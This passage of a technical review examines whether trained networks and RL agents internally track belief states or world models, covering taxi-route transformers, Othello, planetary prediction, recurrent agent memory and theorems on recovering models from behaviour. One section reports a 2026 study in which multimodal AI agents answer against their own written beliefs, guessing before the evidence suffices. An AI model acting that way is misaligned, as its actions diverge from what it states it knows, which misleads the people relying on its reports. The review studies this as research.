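Training puts little weight on rare histories. Suppose one training position in 1,000 is unusual, and the network gives 10% of its probability there to illegal turns. This adds about 0.0001 to the average loss, whereas the loss at an even choice between two streets is 0.69. But a ride that spends 20 turns in such positions stays legal only 12% of the time.

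The gap is wider for the networks trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues built the test pairs from random walks, which almost never occur in shortest-route data. A network could predict shortest routes perfectly and still make arbitrary predictions after a random walk. It would also do badly on distinction recall, because an ideal predictor of shortest routes gives no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. So the measures partly reflect how narrow these networks' training data is.

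The same effect appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games, that had looked similar in earlier tests. The synthetic-game network scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0.00 and 0.27. A perfect predictor of champions' moves would also have low recall, since champions avoid bad legal moves, but this explains the compression score less well.

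These results show that low training loss alone is not enough to make a network treat histories as the states of the world require. They do not contradict the exact theorems, because none of these networks was an exact predictor. The regret bounds of 2025 and 2026 address how far from optimal a system can be before its memory may merge different histories.

### A good map and an unreliable position

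A network may have an accurate internal map even when the map reconstructed from its routes is inaccurate. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) computed a direction for each intersection from the random-walk network's activations, by averaging them over many visits to that intersection and subtracting the overall average. At the best layer, comparing the current activations with these directions identified the position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

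They also tested whether the network uses this information. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the network's representation of the taxi's position with that of another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. This is direct evidence for both halves of step 6, that the network represents the belief in a readable form and acts on that belief.

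Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to how the network stores its map. It represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make a wrong intersection the most active one, and the network picks a turn that is legal there. The signal weakens sharply when a ride has taken at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its goal. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the map-drawing test.

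A low compression score often comes from errors the network makes during the long continuation, after its activations already show that the two routes end at the same intersection. Among 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 failed the test, but in every one of those the activations showed the correct intersection after both routes. Keeping the routes fixed and moving the destination further away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

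This explanation is probably right but incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position signal after every turn, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score.

Their defence also covers only the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably identified the position at only 13% and 17% of intersections. The linear probe of 2024 found the position more than 90% of the time in these networks. The two methods' figures count different things, but they show how much the answer can depend on the probe.

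Making the network larger does not obviously solve the problem. A random-walk network with 384 numbers per position completed 78% of the hardest detour rides, while one with 1,600 completed 63%. Changing the training objective may help more. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, and reports a compression score of 0.71. In the tests by Beckmann and colleagues, a network trained this way scored 0.56, only slightly above the 0.52 of an ordinary network of the same size. Training data can also matter for pretrained language models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports partial recovery after fine-tuning, or further training, on curated planning data.

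### Testing how a network generalizes

A network may predict next tokens well and still lack a world model that it can apply to other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues designed the inductive-bias probe to test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). If a network has learned a particular world model, its inductive bias on new tasks should follow the states of that model.

In one of their tests, a token moves left or right along a line of five positions. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories, and record the labels it predicts for new ones. They repeat this for 100 labellings. Two histories that end in the same position should always get the same label, and two that end in different positions should often get different ones. They score each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation to the positions.

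These scores are again versions of steps 5 and 4, but for tasks that arrive after training, like the later games in Wentworth's theorem, except that the network learns each new task from only 100 examples. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different ones. An LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

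### Planets without Newton

In the best-known part of the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the relevant state is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

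The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data returned cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) for one sample of the predictions and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple learner that received the true state.

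Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample is too strong. The five samples were random draws from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network, so the odd formulas more likely mean that its predictions follow no simple law and that the program fitted the noise.

A second, less serious worry is that the force depends on a planet's mass, which a perfect predictor has no more reason to track than the tiger agent has to track the coin. In the main data, every star is at least 500 times as heavy as its planets, so a planet's own mass hardly affects its path. But the network also failed in two experiments that reduce this problem. The solar-system test scaled the forces for each planet, which removes the mass, and the other experiment used pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

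Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and the encoding did not indicate which bins were neighbours. In the trained network, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its token had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

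Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simplified orbits, representing coordinates as plain numbers and adding noise to the inputs to make the networks robust to their own errors. When a network was given only the last two positions, a linear formula recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse could be recovered with an R² of about 0.998. The networks given 100 positions also predicted better.

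Under the belief-state theorem, both descriptions are sufficient for prediction. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its future, and so do its ellipse, direction of travel and place on the ellipse. In their reply, Liu and colleagues simulated only stars of the same mass. They read the force out with linear probes but did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so nobody knows whether their "Newtonian" network would pass it.

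The inductive-bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on a few examples, also does not directly test whether the network contains a piece of information. In Othello, a pretrained transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained copy. It scored 0.70 against the copy's 0.71 for treating the same board alike, and 0.62 against 0.84 for separating different boards. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which player had more pieces, the pretrained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Pretraining had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. This may be partly because the network tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, even the wrong boards often had exactly the right set of legal moves.

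## Agents trained by reinforcement learning and their memory

Training a network to predict corrects it on every token in its data, whether or not the token matters for anything else. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, and training adjusts its weights according to the reward that follows. Training therefore favours remembering a difference between two histories only if the difference affects reward. The network's actions also determine which histories it learns from.

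Both effects appear in the tiger problem. An agent trained on reward gains nothing by tracking the coin under the cloth unless one of its goals involves the coin. If the agent starts out opening a door on every turn, it never hears a growl, so it can't learn that growls are worth remembering. An agent that already plays the tiger counter perfectly opens a door whenever one side leads by two, so it never reaches a lead of three, and training does not shape its memory of that case. Developers usually widen the range of histories by making the agent act at random some of the time, which is called exploration.

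The training method also matters. Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(h, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect after history h if it takes action a and plays as well as possible from then on. After each step, training moves the estimate towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h′, a′), where r is the reward just received and h′ is the longer history. In the tiger problem, if b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth

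110b − 100 + 0.95 V₀ ≈ 110b − 81.6

An observer who knows this formula can solve it for b, and so can recover the belief from the output of a network that has learned the exact Q-function. The counter is enough to produce the same play, but it doesn't contain a probability.

But an agent can play perfectly without exact value estimates. At b = 0.5, opening the right-hand door is worth about −26.6 and listening is worth 19.4. A network that estimated the value of opening that door at −10 would still listen.

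### "Or equivalently on the belief"

Papers on reinforcement learning often justify giving an agent memory by citing the belief-state theorem. In a typical example, *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) write that the best action depends on the whole history, "or equivalently" on the belief. They add that finding the exact belief takes too much computation, so deep reinforcement learning summarises the history in a learned vector instead.

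Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, explain why one might expect a recurrent network's memory to resemble the belief. The network computes its new memory from its old memory, the last action and the new observation, just as the belief update computes the new belief from the old belief and the same two inputs. Since the belief is sufficient for acting optimally, the belief update would be a suitable rule for the network to learn. They treat this as a hypothesis and test it.

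"Equivalently" is correct about the best action (step 1 of the six), but it doesn't establish what the learned vector contains. The similarity between the two update rules doesn't establish this either, because every recurrent network updates its memory this way, including one that records every growl.

Nasir and colleagues caution that an agent trained on reward represents only what predicts its reward, "which may be very little" when rewards are rare. They tested agents on 60 tasks in a grid world where the agent sees only a small window, is told neither the goal nor the rules, and gets a single reward if it succeeds within 243 steps. They trained some agents to also predict a short description of their own situation, including their position, goal, current subgoal and what they were carrying. A simulator supplied most of the correct description. In one family of tasks, where the agent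 first had to make the object it needed, the added prediction improved results on every task. On the hardest family, agents did badly with or without it.

Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024) warn more directly in *The Wasserstein Believer* that methods using recurrent networks aim at a sufficient statistic but "lack guarantees of success", and that the networks may lose information and settle on worse policies. They add that common remedies, such as also training the network to predict distant observations, provide no guarantee either.

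The Wasserstein Belief Updater learns a simplified model of the environment and uses it to teach a second network the Bayesian belief update. The agent chooses its actions from that network's output. The method guarantees how well the learned beliefs support good decisions, but only if the agent can see the environment's true state during training. That is realistic in a simulator, where the state can be read from the computer's memory. The method also measures the average error in the beliefs over the histories that the agent's policy tends to produce. So the guarantee requires training on beliefs directly, with information that an agent learning from reward alone doesn't have.

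### Translating a network's memory into counts

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares trained networks with ideal agents on 14 small tasks for which the best solution is known. In ten of them, the network predicts draws from a source with a hidden setting, such as a coin of unknown bias. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the lever it pulls. Each 20-step episode has a new hidden setting. The weights stay fixed during an episode, so the network can adapt only through its memory. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning.

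For the coin, the belief is a probability distribution over possible biases, and it depends only on the number of heads and tails so far. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads therefore give the same belief. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability of another head is 0.6 after either sequence.

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task. On the bandit tasks, the ones trained by reward, they compared the agents' rewards rather than their actions, since more than one policy can be optimal. The trained networks performed almost exactly like the ideal agents, so step 2 held.

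Mikulik and colleagues then examined the recurrent network's memory, using the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a way to translate N's states into M's states so that, given the same inputs, the translated states follow the path M would take and produce the same outputs. They trained small networks to translate between the recurrent network's memory and the ideal agent's running totals, in both directions, and tested the translations on new episodes.

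Translating memory into totals works only if the memory differs whenever the beliefs differ, which is step 4. This translation worked well on both kinds of task. Translating totals into memory works only if histories with the same belief share a memory state, which is step 5. This translation often gave states from which the recurrent network produced different outputs.

Mikulik and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the network keeps some of the order of events, so that heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to different memory states. They note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards a minimal memory. Wentworth's theorem fills this gap with an assumption.

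Part of the mismatch could come from the method. The researchers described the network's memory by the two to four directions in which it varied most. To translate totals into memory, they set the values along those directions and left all others at their average. After training, those directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation, depending on the task, so the translated state lacked the rest. If the missing part affected the output, the translation would fail even for a network that merged all the right histories.

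The evidence for step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because translating memory into totals often worked about as well before training as after it. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an untrained recurrent network with many units tends to send each history to its own memory state. Such a network would contain the belief only in the sense that a complete recording of the tosses does. Training clearly taught these networks to produce the right outputs, but testing only whether their memory contains the belief can't show that training put it there.

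### A maze with one thing to remember

Lambrechts and colleagues tested agents in worlds where the hidden state changes as the agent acts. They trained five kinds of recurrent network by Q-learning and regularly measured the mutual information between the network's memory and the correct belief. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it with a separate neural network that gives a lower bound.

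The simplest world, the T-Maze, is a corridor with a junction at the end. The agent learns from its first observation whether the treasure is up or down from the junction. Finding the treasure earns a reward of 4 and bumping into a wall incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the agent should walk to the end and turn the right way. A corridor 50 steps long has 51 positions and two possible places for the treasure, for a total of 102 states. The moves are reliable, so an ideal observer always knows the state. Because a good agent visits every state equally often, the observer's belief carries log₂ 102, or about 6.7, bits of information about the state.

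The best networks reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information with the belief, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. Across networks and stages of training, return and mutual information had a linear correlation of 0.82. Networks that had difficulty reaching a high return, such as the LSTM, also had less information about the belief. With a corridor of 100 steps, the correlation was 0.53, and the minimum among the best agents was again 5 bits.

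If the agent can see when it has reached the junction, perfect play takes one bit of memory, to store whether to turn up or down. The networks' extra bits probably come from the training method. When k moves remain before the turn, the best action has a value of 4 × 0.98ᵏ, which rises from about 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. To estimate this value correctly, a network has to track how far the agent has walked, even though the best action is the same all along the corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues note more generally that the Q-function usually requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does. The 5-bit minimum therefore depends on these networks and how they were trained, and does not follow from optimal behaviour alone.

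A correlation between mutual information and return also doesn't show that the belief improves play, since both rise during training. Mutual information also reveals little about how the memory is organised. Because the belief is a function of the history, a network that recorded its entire history would have the highest possible mutual information. The measurements are evidence for step 4, on average over the histories the agent meets, but they don't settle steps 5 and 6.

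The researchers also found that the memory contained information about the belief when the histories came from partly or completely random actions. This information grew during training too, but the more random the actions were, the less of it there was. The researchers attribute its presence partly to exploration, which had exposed the networks to varied histories.

In the T-Maze, an agent choosing among the four directions at random would take about 5,100 steps on average to reach the end of the 50-step corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore made the agent's random actions go right half the time, which cuts the average to about 150 steps. They reasonably regarded exploration as a separate problem from the one they were studying, but the design of the experiment still helped determine which histories the memory learned from.

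### Forgetting what doesn't matter

The same study tested a case much like the coin under the cloth. It added hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the agent's memory came to hold more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. This happened in the T-Maze and in Mountain Hike, where an agent must climb a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude.

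So the networks discarded some useless information without any explicit penalty on memory. An untrained network passes on whatever it receives. A plausible explanation is that training then uses the network's limited number of units for more useful information.

The forgetting was incomplete: in the T-Maze with four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about those variables than about the position and the treasure, because they were so unpredictable that there was much more to know about them. Forgetting irrelevant variables is also only part of step 5, since the networks might still have kept the order of relevant observations, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected theirs did.

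The memory also kept changing in both ways long after the agent had reached the best possible return, so improvements in return can't explain these late changes. They may have come from Q-learning, which keeps correcting errors in the estimated values, even errors too small to affect any action.

### When a linear memory can carry the belief

A result from 2026 concerns what a simple kind of memory is able to hold. In a linear recurrent network, each new memory is a matrix times the old memory, plus a term computed from the latest input:

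zₖ = A zₖ₋₁ + φ(inputₖ)

The function φ may be nonlinear. Such networks train quickly and do well on tasks with hidden information, which is puzzling because Bayes' rule isn't linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain part of this by working with logarithms. Let w be the logarithms of the unnormalised probabilities of the states. The update is then

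wₖ = log(T exp(wₖ₋₁)) + log Pr(observationₖ | state)

where T is the matrix of transition probabilities. The second term depends only on the observation, so it can be part of φ. The first is nonlinear in general, because exp(w) gets mixed across states before the logarithm is taken. But suppose each state leads to exactly one next state, and no two lead to the same one. Then T only reorders the entries, and log(T exp(w)) equals Tw. The whole update is linear, and a linear memory with one number per state can carry the exact belief in this form.

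Listening in the tiger problem meets this condition because the tiger stays put. A growl on the left adds log 0.85 to the entry for "tiger on the left" and log 0.15 to the other, so the gap between them grows by about 1.73. A growl on the right lowers it by the same amount. The gap is therefore the count of left growls minus right growls, multiplied by 1.73. Opening a door breaks the condition because the tiger then moves at random, but the network could handle this by multiplying its memory by zero.

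Zhao and colleagues also prove the result for deterministic worlds in which several states can lead to the same next state. In that case φ needs the last few observations and the time step. They extend the reordering case to worlds where the agent's actions determine how the state changes, using a matrix that depends on the action.

These are existence results. Zhao and colleagues build the filter from a known T and known observation probabilities, and the proofs don't involve training. They also note that the φ in their construction has an unusual structure for deep learning, so it is an open question how well standard networks can approximate it.

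For worlds that are only nearly deterministic, the paper proves something weaker. If a filter slightly discounts its old memory at each step, its error rate in identifying the true state goes to zero as surprise moves become rarer, about as fast as the ideal filter's. This guarantees a good best guess but not a correct belief, a difference that matters when a robot is unsure whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

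The construction also suggests a format for step 6 that the transformer experiments did not test for. If an agent's memory holds logarithms, a linear regression from memory to probabilities will fit badly. In the tiger problem, the stored value would rise in equal steps as the lead grows from 0 to 3, but the probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.85, 0.97 and 0.995. A poor fit would then mean only that the researcher had tested for the wrong function of the belief.

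### Replacing the network with a small machine

Another question is how much of a trained agent's memory its behaviour requires. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) present a system called Lexpop in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Lexpop trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning and then builds a finite-state controller that imitates it. A finite-state controller is a machine like the tiger counter, except that its rules may involve chance.

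They do this because nobody can calculate exactly how well a recurrent network performs. Its memory is a list of real numbers with infinitely many possible values, so developers estimate its performance by running it many times. A controller with finitely many memory states n, in a world with finitely many states s, has only finitely many combinations (s, n). The value of each combination is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next combination. This gives a system of equations that a computer can solve. The tiger counter has ten combinations.

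Hudák and colleagues report that the controllers often perform about as well as the networks they imitate, and that Lexpop outperforms leading methods that work from a model of the environment on problems with many states. Some of those methods compute beliefs, which becomes impractical in large problems. Each update takes time proportional to the square of the number of states, and the number of reachable beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the game.

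When an extracted controller matches a network's score, the task evidently doesn't need whatever else the network remembers. But the match can't show whether the network holds beliefs, because both extraction methods learn only from the network's behaviour, and very different memories can produce the same behaviour.

### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

None of the memory experiments above establishes that an agent acts on the belief it holds, which is the second half of step 6. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, using three AI models that take in images and text. The models gather evidence step by step and choose when to answer. In one task, the agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. Before each action, the agent writes down the answers it still considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4".

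The simulator has the rules of each game, so it can compute the exact belief at every turn on two of the three benchmarks. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own line still listed several answers, the untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Training on the final result did not fix this. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, which rewarded only correct final answers, changed accuracy by −1.0 and −5.1 percentage points on average. The reward isn't obviously at fault. If the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup settles the matter and reduces the reward only slightly through the time discount. An agent that maximised expected reward and read its evidence correctly would lift the cup. But training works from individual episodes, and a lucky guess earns the same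 credit as a well-supported answer. With one of the methods, 19% to 53% of the groups of episodes it compared had identical rewards within the group by the end, so the model could learn nothing from them. The failure is therefore in step 2, because training did not reach the optimum that the reward defines.

Sin and colleagues then scored each action with a planner that knows the exact belief. The planner looks ahead and rates the possible actions, and the agent's reward depends on the rating of the action it chose. In the example, guessing cup 4 scores −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there, and lifting another cup scores about 0. They also tried rewarding the written line for matching the exact belief. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, one of the three models, after each kind of training with the same amount of data. RoboQuest consists of tasks in simulated kitchens.

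| What training rewarded | HiddenGames (games seen in training, new set-ups) | Pro-Worlds (new games) | RoboQuest (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| The written belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| The action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding only the written belief did not help, and accuracy fell on tasks not used in training. Rewarding the action helped on all three benchmarks. In the main runs, which rewarded only the action, the three models answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their written belief listed several answers.

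The trained models were more accurate than the untrained ones mainly because they kept searching for longer. The share of episodes in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on HiddenGames, from 0.4% to 12% on Pro-Worlds and from 36% to 74% on RoboQuest. They did not gather more evidence per search step, and at any given level of evidence their answers were no more accurate than those of the untrained models. Over all turns, their stated beliefs matched the exact belief more often than before training in some settings and less often in others.

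These results separate holding a belief from using it more clearly than the memory experiments do, but the belief here is a line of text, which may not match what the model's activations represent. The agents also received their full history of actions and observations at every turn, so they had no need to remember it. And the same model writes the line and then chooses the action, so both may reflect something else in its activations. Editing the line and checking whether the next action changes would test whether the action depends on it.

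The trained models followed their lines closely, even when the lines were wrong. In tasks with cups, lamps and other objects on a table, when the line listed a single answer, the models answered on 78.6% of turns if the evidence was sufficient and on 78.5% if it was not. At the end of the episodes in which they answered, the single answer on the line was correct only 57% of the time.

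## Recovering a world model from the choices of a goal-following agent

A researcher can also study only an agent's choices, without examining its memory or written statements. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that when an agent does well enough on a broad enough set of goals, an outsider can use its choices to estimate the transition function T(s, a, s′), which describes how its environment behaves. This function is what they mean by a world model, and the belief-state theorem assumes that the agent already has it. Their proof doesn't use that theorem, because the agent sees the full state of its world at every step and so has no uncertainty about the state to track.

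Richens and Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In the 2025 paper, the environment stays fixed and the goals vary, so the agent needs less knowledge. Suppose a state records whether a boiler is on and whether a radiator is hot, and the two always change together. An agent can reach its goals by knowing how its actions change the pair. It needs to know which causes which only if somebody alters the set-up, for instance by warming the radiator with a blowlamp.

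### Competence as the premise

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. They also assume that it is "communicating", meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

The environment has no reward function. A goal is a condition on the agent's future path, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and turn on the dishwasher in the next step". Goals can be chained into a longer goal, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in the chain. A goal can also combine several chains with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. It should attempt whichever is more likely to work.

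The agent deterministically picks an action based on a goal and the history so far. The theorem's premise is that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve, where δ is the agent's regret. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

### Betting on a sticky door

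Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3, and a robot can always close the door and try again. Its goal is either to raise its left arm now and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm now and then have the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should raise the arm that goes with the likelier outcome.

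| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right arm |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left arm |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

An optimal robot switches arms at k = 3. The outsider, who sees only the first moves, divides 3 by the ten pushes and estimates the probability at 0.3. With only ten pushes, this estimate is rough, since the robot would switch at 3 for any true probability from about 0.26 to 0.36. The thresholds work like the ticket prices in Wentworth's setting, where the price at which an agent stops buying reveals its posterior.

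A less competent robot blurs the switch. With δ = 0.4, it may already raise its left arm at k = 2, because a 0.38 chance is more than 60% of 0.62. It can't do so at k = 1 or keep raising its right arm at k = 3, so the outsider's estimate is either 0.2 or 0.3. In general, if T̂ is the estimate of a transition probability T, then

|T̂ − T| ≤ √( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N pushes has depth 2N + 1, because each push takes two links and the raised arm adds one. With 1,000 pushes and regret δ = 0.1, the error for the sticky door is at most 0.015. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 at the same δ takes about 2,300 pushes. With 1,000 pushes, raising δ to 0.5 increases the error bound only to about 0.02. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

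The method can miss rare events. Suppose each push has a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking the hinge, and a repair is possible. The hinge survives 1,000 pushes with probability 0.61, so an optimal robot always bets that it won't break. The robot would bet the same way if the hinge were unbreakable, so the outsider estimates the chance of breaking as zero in both cases. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals need not learn such transitions. This is a serious gap if the purpose of recovering the model is to find out whether the agent knows about rare disasters.

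### Goals that end after one step

The bound gives nothing useful at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give a useful bound there. They consider myopic agents, whose goals are only about the state right after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to produce the desired state, without knowing how likely that is.

The proof uses a world where every action has the same effect. Any choice is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities are. So an optimal myopic agent's choices can't rule out any value for any single transition probability.

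The agent's choices can still show how actions compare. If the robot pushes instead of waiting when the goal is an open door, then pushing is at least as likely as waiting to result in an open door.

### An experiment on an agent with a model

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The researchers then recovered the transition probabilities with a simpler version of the algorithm and compared them with the true ones. The table gives the average error.

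| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent in the experiments failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked when average regret was low, which suggests that the theorem's premise is stricter than necessary.

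The experiment can't show that competent agents in general contain models, because these agents had one by design. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. It chose its first move by comparing powers of its own estimate, and the recovery algorithm reverses that comparison. The error in the recovered model is therefore probably mostly the agent's own estimation error. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each pair of state and action about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. The experiment does show that the method can recover a model from behaviour without access to the agent's internals. A test on an agent trained without a separate model would have been more informative.

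### Recoverable from the policy, represented in the agent

Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, partly because the same algorithm works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. With a linear probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. Their algorithm involves no fitting, and it returns different probabilities for different environments, so the information must come from the agent. They add that a network's choices are a function of its activations, so any information in the choices must be in the activations too.

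The design of the goals adds to the case because the robot at the door has to raise an arm before its first push, so it must already have the information it needs to choose well. It can't rely on the approach the roboticist Rodney Brooks described in 1991, when he argued that an intelligent agent needs no internal representations because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep consulting it.

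This establishes that the agent holds information about the transition probabilities but, as with the tiger counter, it doesn't show how the agent stores that information. Suppose two machines make the same choices. One stores the number 0.3 for the door and calculates every bet from it. The other stores a thousand separate entries, one for each threshold, which read "left" or "right". The outsider recovers the same probability from both, but no single part of the second machine holds it. Changing 0.3 to 0.6 in the first machine changes all its bets on the door consistently, while changing one entry in the second changes only one bet.

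This difference matters for step 6 of the argument about trained systems, which requires the memory to hold the relevant quantity in a readable form that the system uses. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't prove what the agent *knows*, or that it uses the model for planning or anything else. To show that it does use the model, a researcher would have to change the agent's internal state and see whether its choices change together, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position.

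I think "contain" in the paper's title is fair if it refers to information but misleading if it refers to a component. Richens and colleagues also overstate their result when they say it removes a key motivation for model-free training. A system trained this way might acquire the information as a by-product, and the theorem doesn't show that building an explicit model would be easier.

### How much a single policy reveals

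*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026), a paper from the research group Dovetail, examines how much an agent's choices reveal when it has only one goal. The agent sees the full state and maximises a single reward, which depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. Its policy is a fixed table that assigns one action to each state.

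With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible tables assigning an action to each state. The calculation assumes complete ignorance, with all possible transition functions equally likely. Relabelling the actions in each state can turn any table into any other, so by symmetry each table is best in an equal share of environments, and ties are negligibly rare. Learning which table is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ, which gives n log₂ m bits of information about the transition function. The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward or total reward over a fixed number of steps.

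For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Describing the environment fully takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy gives very little information about each of them. Writing down the table takes exactly the same number of bits, so an optimal policy of this kind carries as much information about its environment as a table of its size can.

The result even covers an agent that cares only about the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This doesn't contradict the finding about myopic agents, because the 46 bits are about which action is better in each state and don't limit any single probability.

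The measure gives the same figure for every optimal table, including one that always picks the same action. An outsider who learns that "always push" is the best policy in some environment gains 46 bits about that environment, even if the device carrying out the policy is a spring that always pushes. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, and the spring needn't have learned anything. The spring resembles the heating controller that is always off and still counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition.

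Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of an internal model, though they describe their figure as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimality requires. The spring example shows that this phrase can mean very little. This objection applies less to Richens and colleagues. A spring may be right about one goal by luck, but an agent is very unlikely to switch arms at the right threshold for thousands of different transitions that way.

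### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent doesn't randomise and that it fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

The result is weaker if the agent can choose randomly, because an agent that raises an arm by coin flip wins half of these either-or bets without knowing anything about the door. Its regret is at most one half, so Cifuentes has to assume that δ is below that. The outsider now looks for the threshold at which the agent starts to favour the other arm. For the sticky door, with 1,000 pushes and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.015 to 0.020.

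Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is more surprising. The goals still refer to the true states, but the agent receives only observations. After raising an arm, the robot can do no better than wander at random. In a finite world where every state is reachable from every other, random wandering will eventually lead it to push the door a thousand times. The goals have no deadline, so the delay doesn't reduce its chance of success. The chance that the door opens at most k times is the same as before, and the robot's first move reveals the same transition probability.

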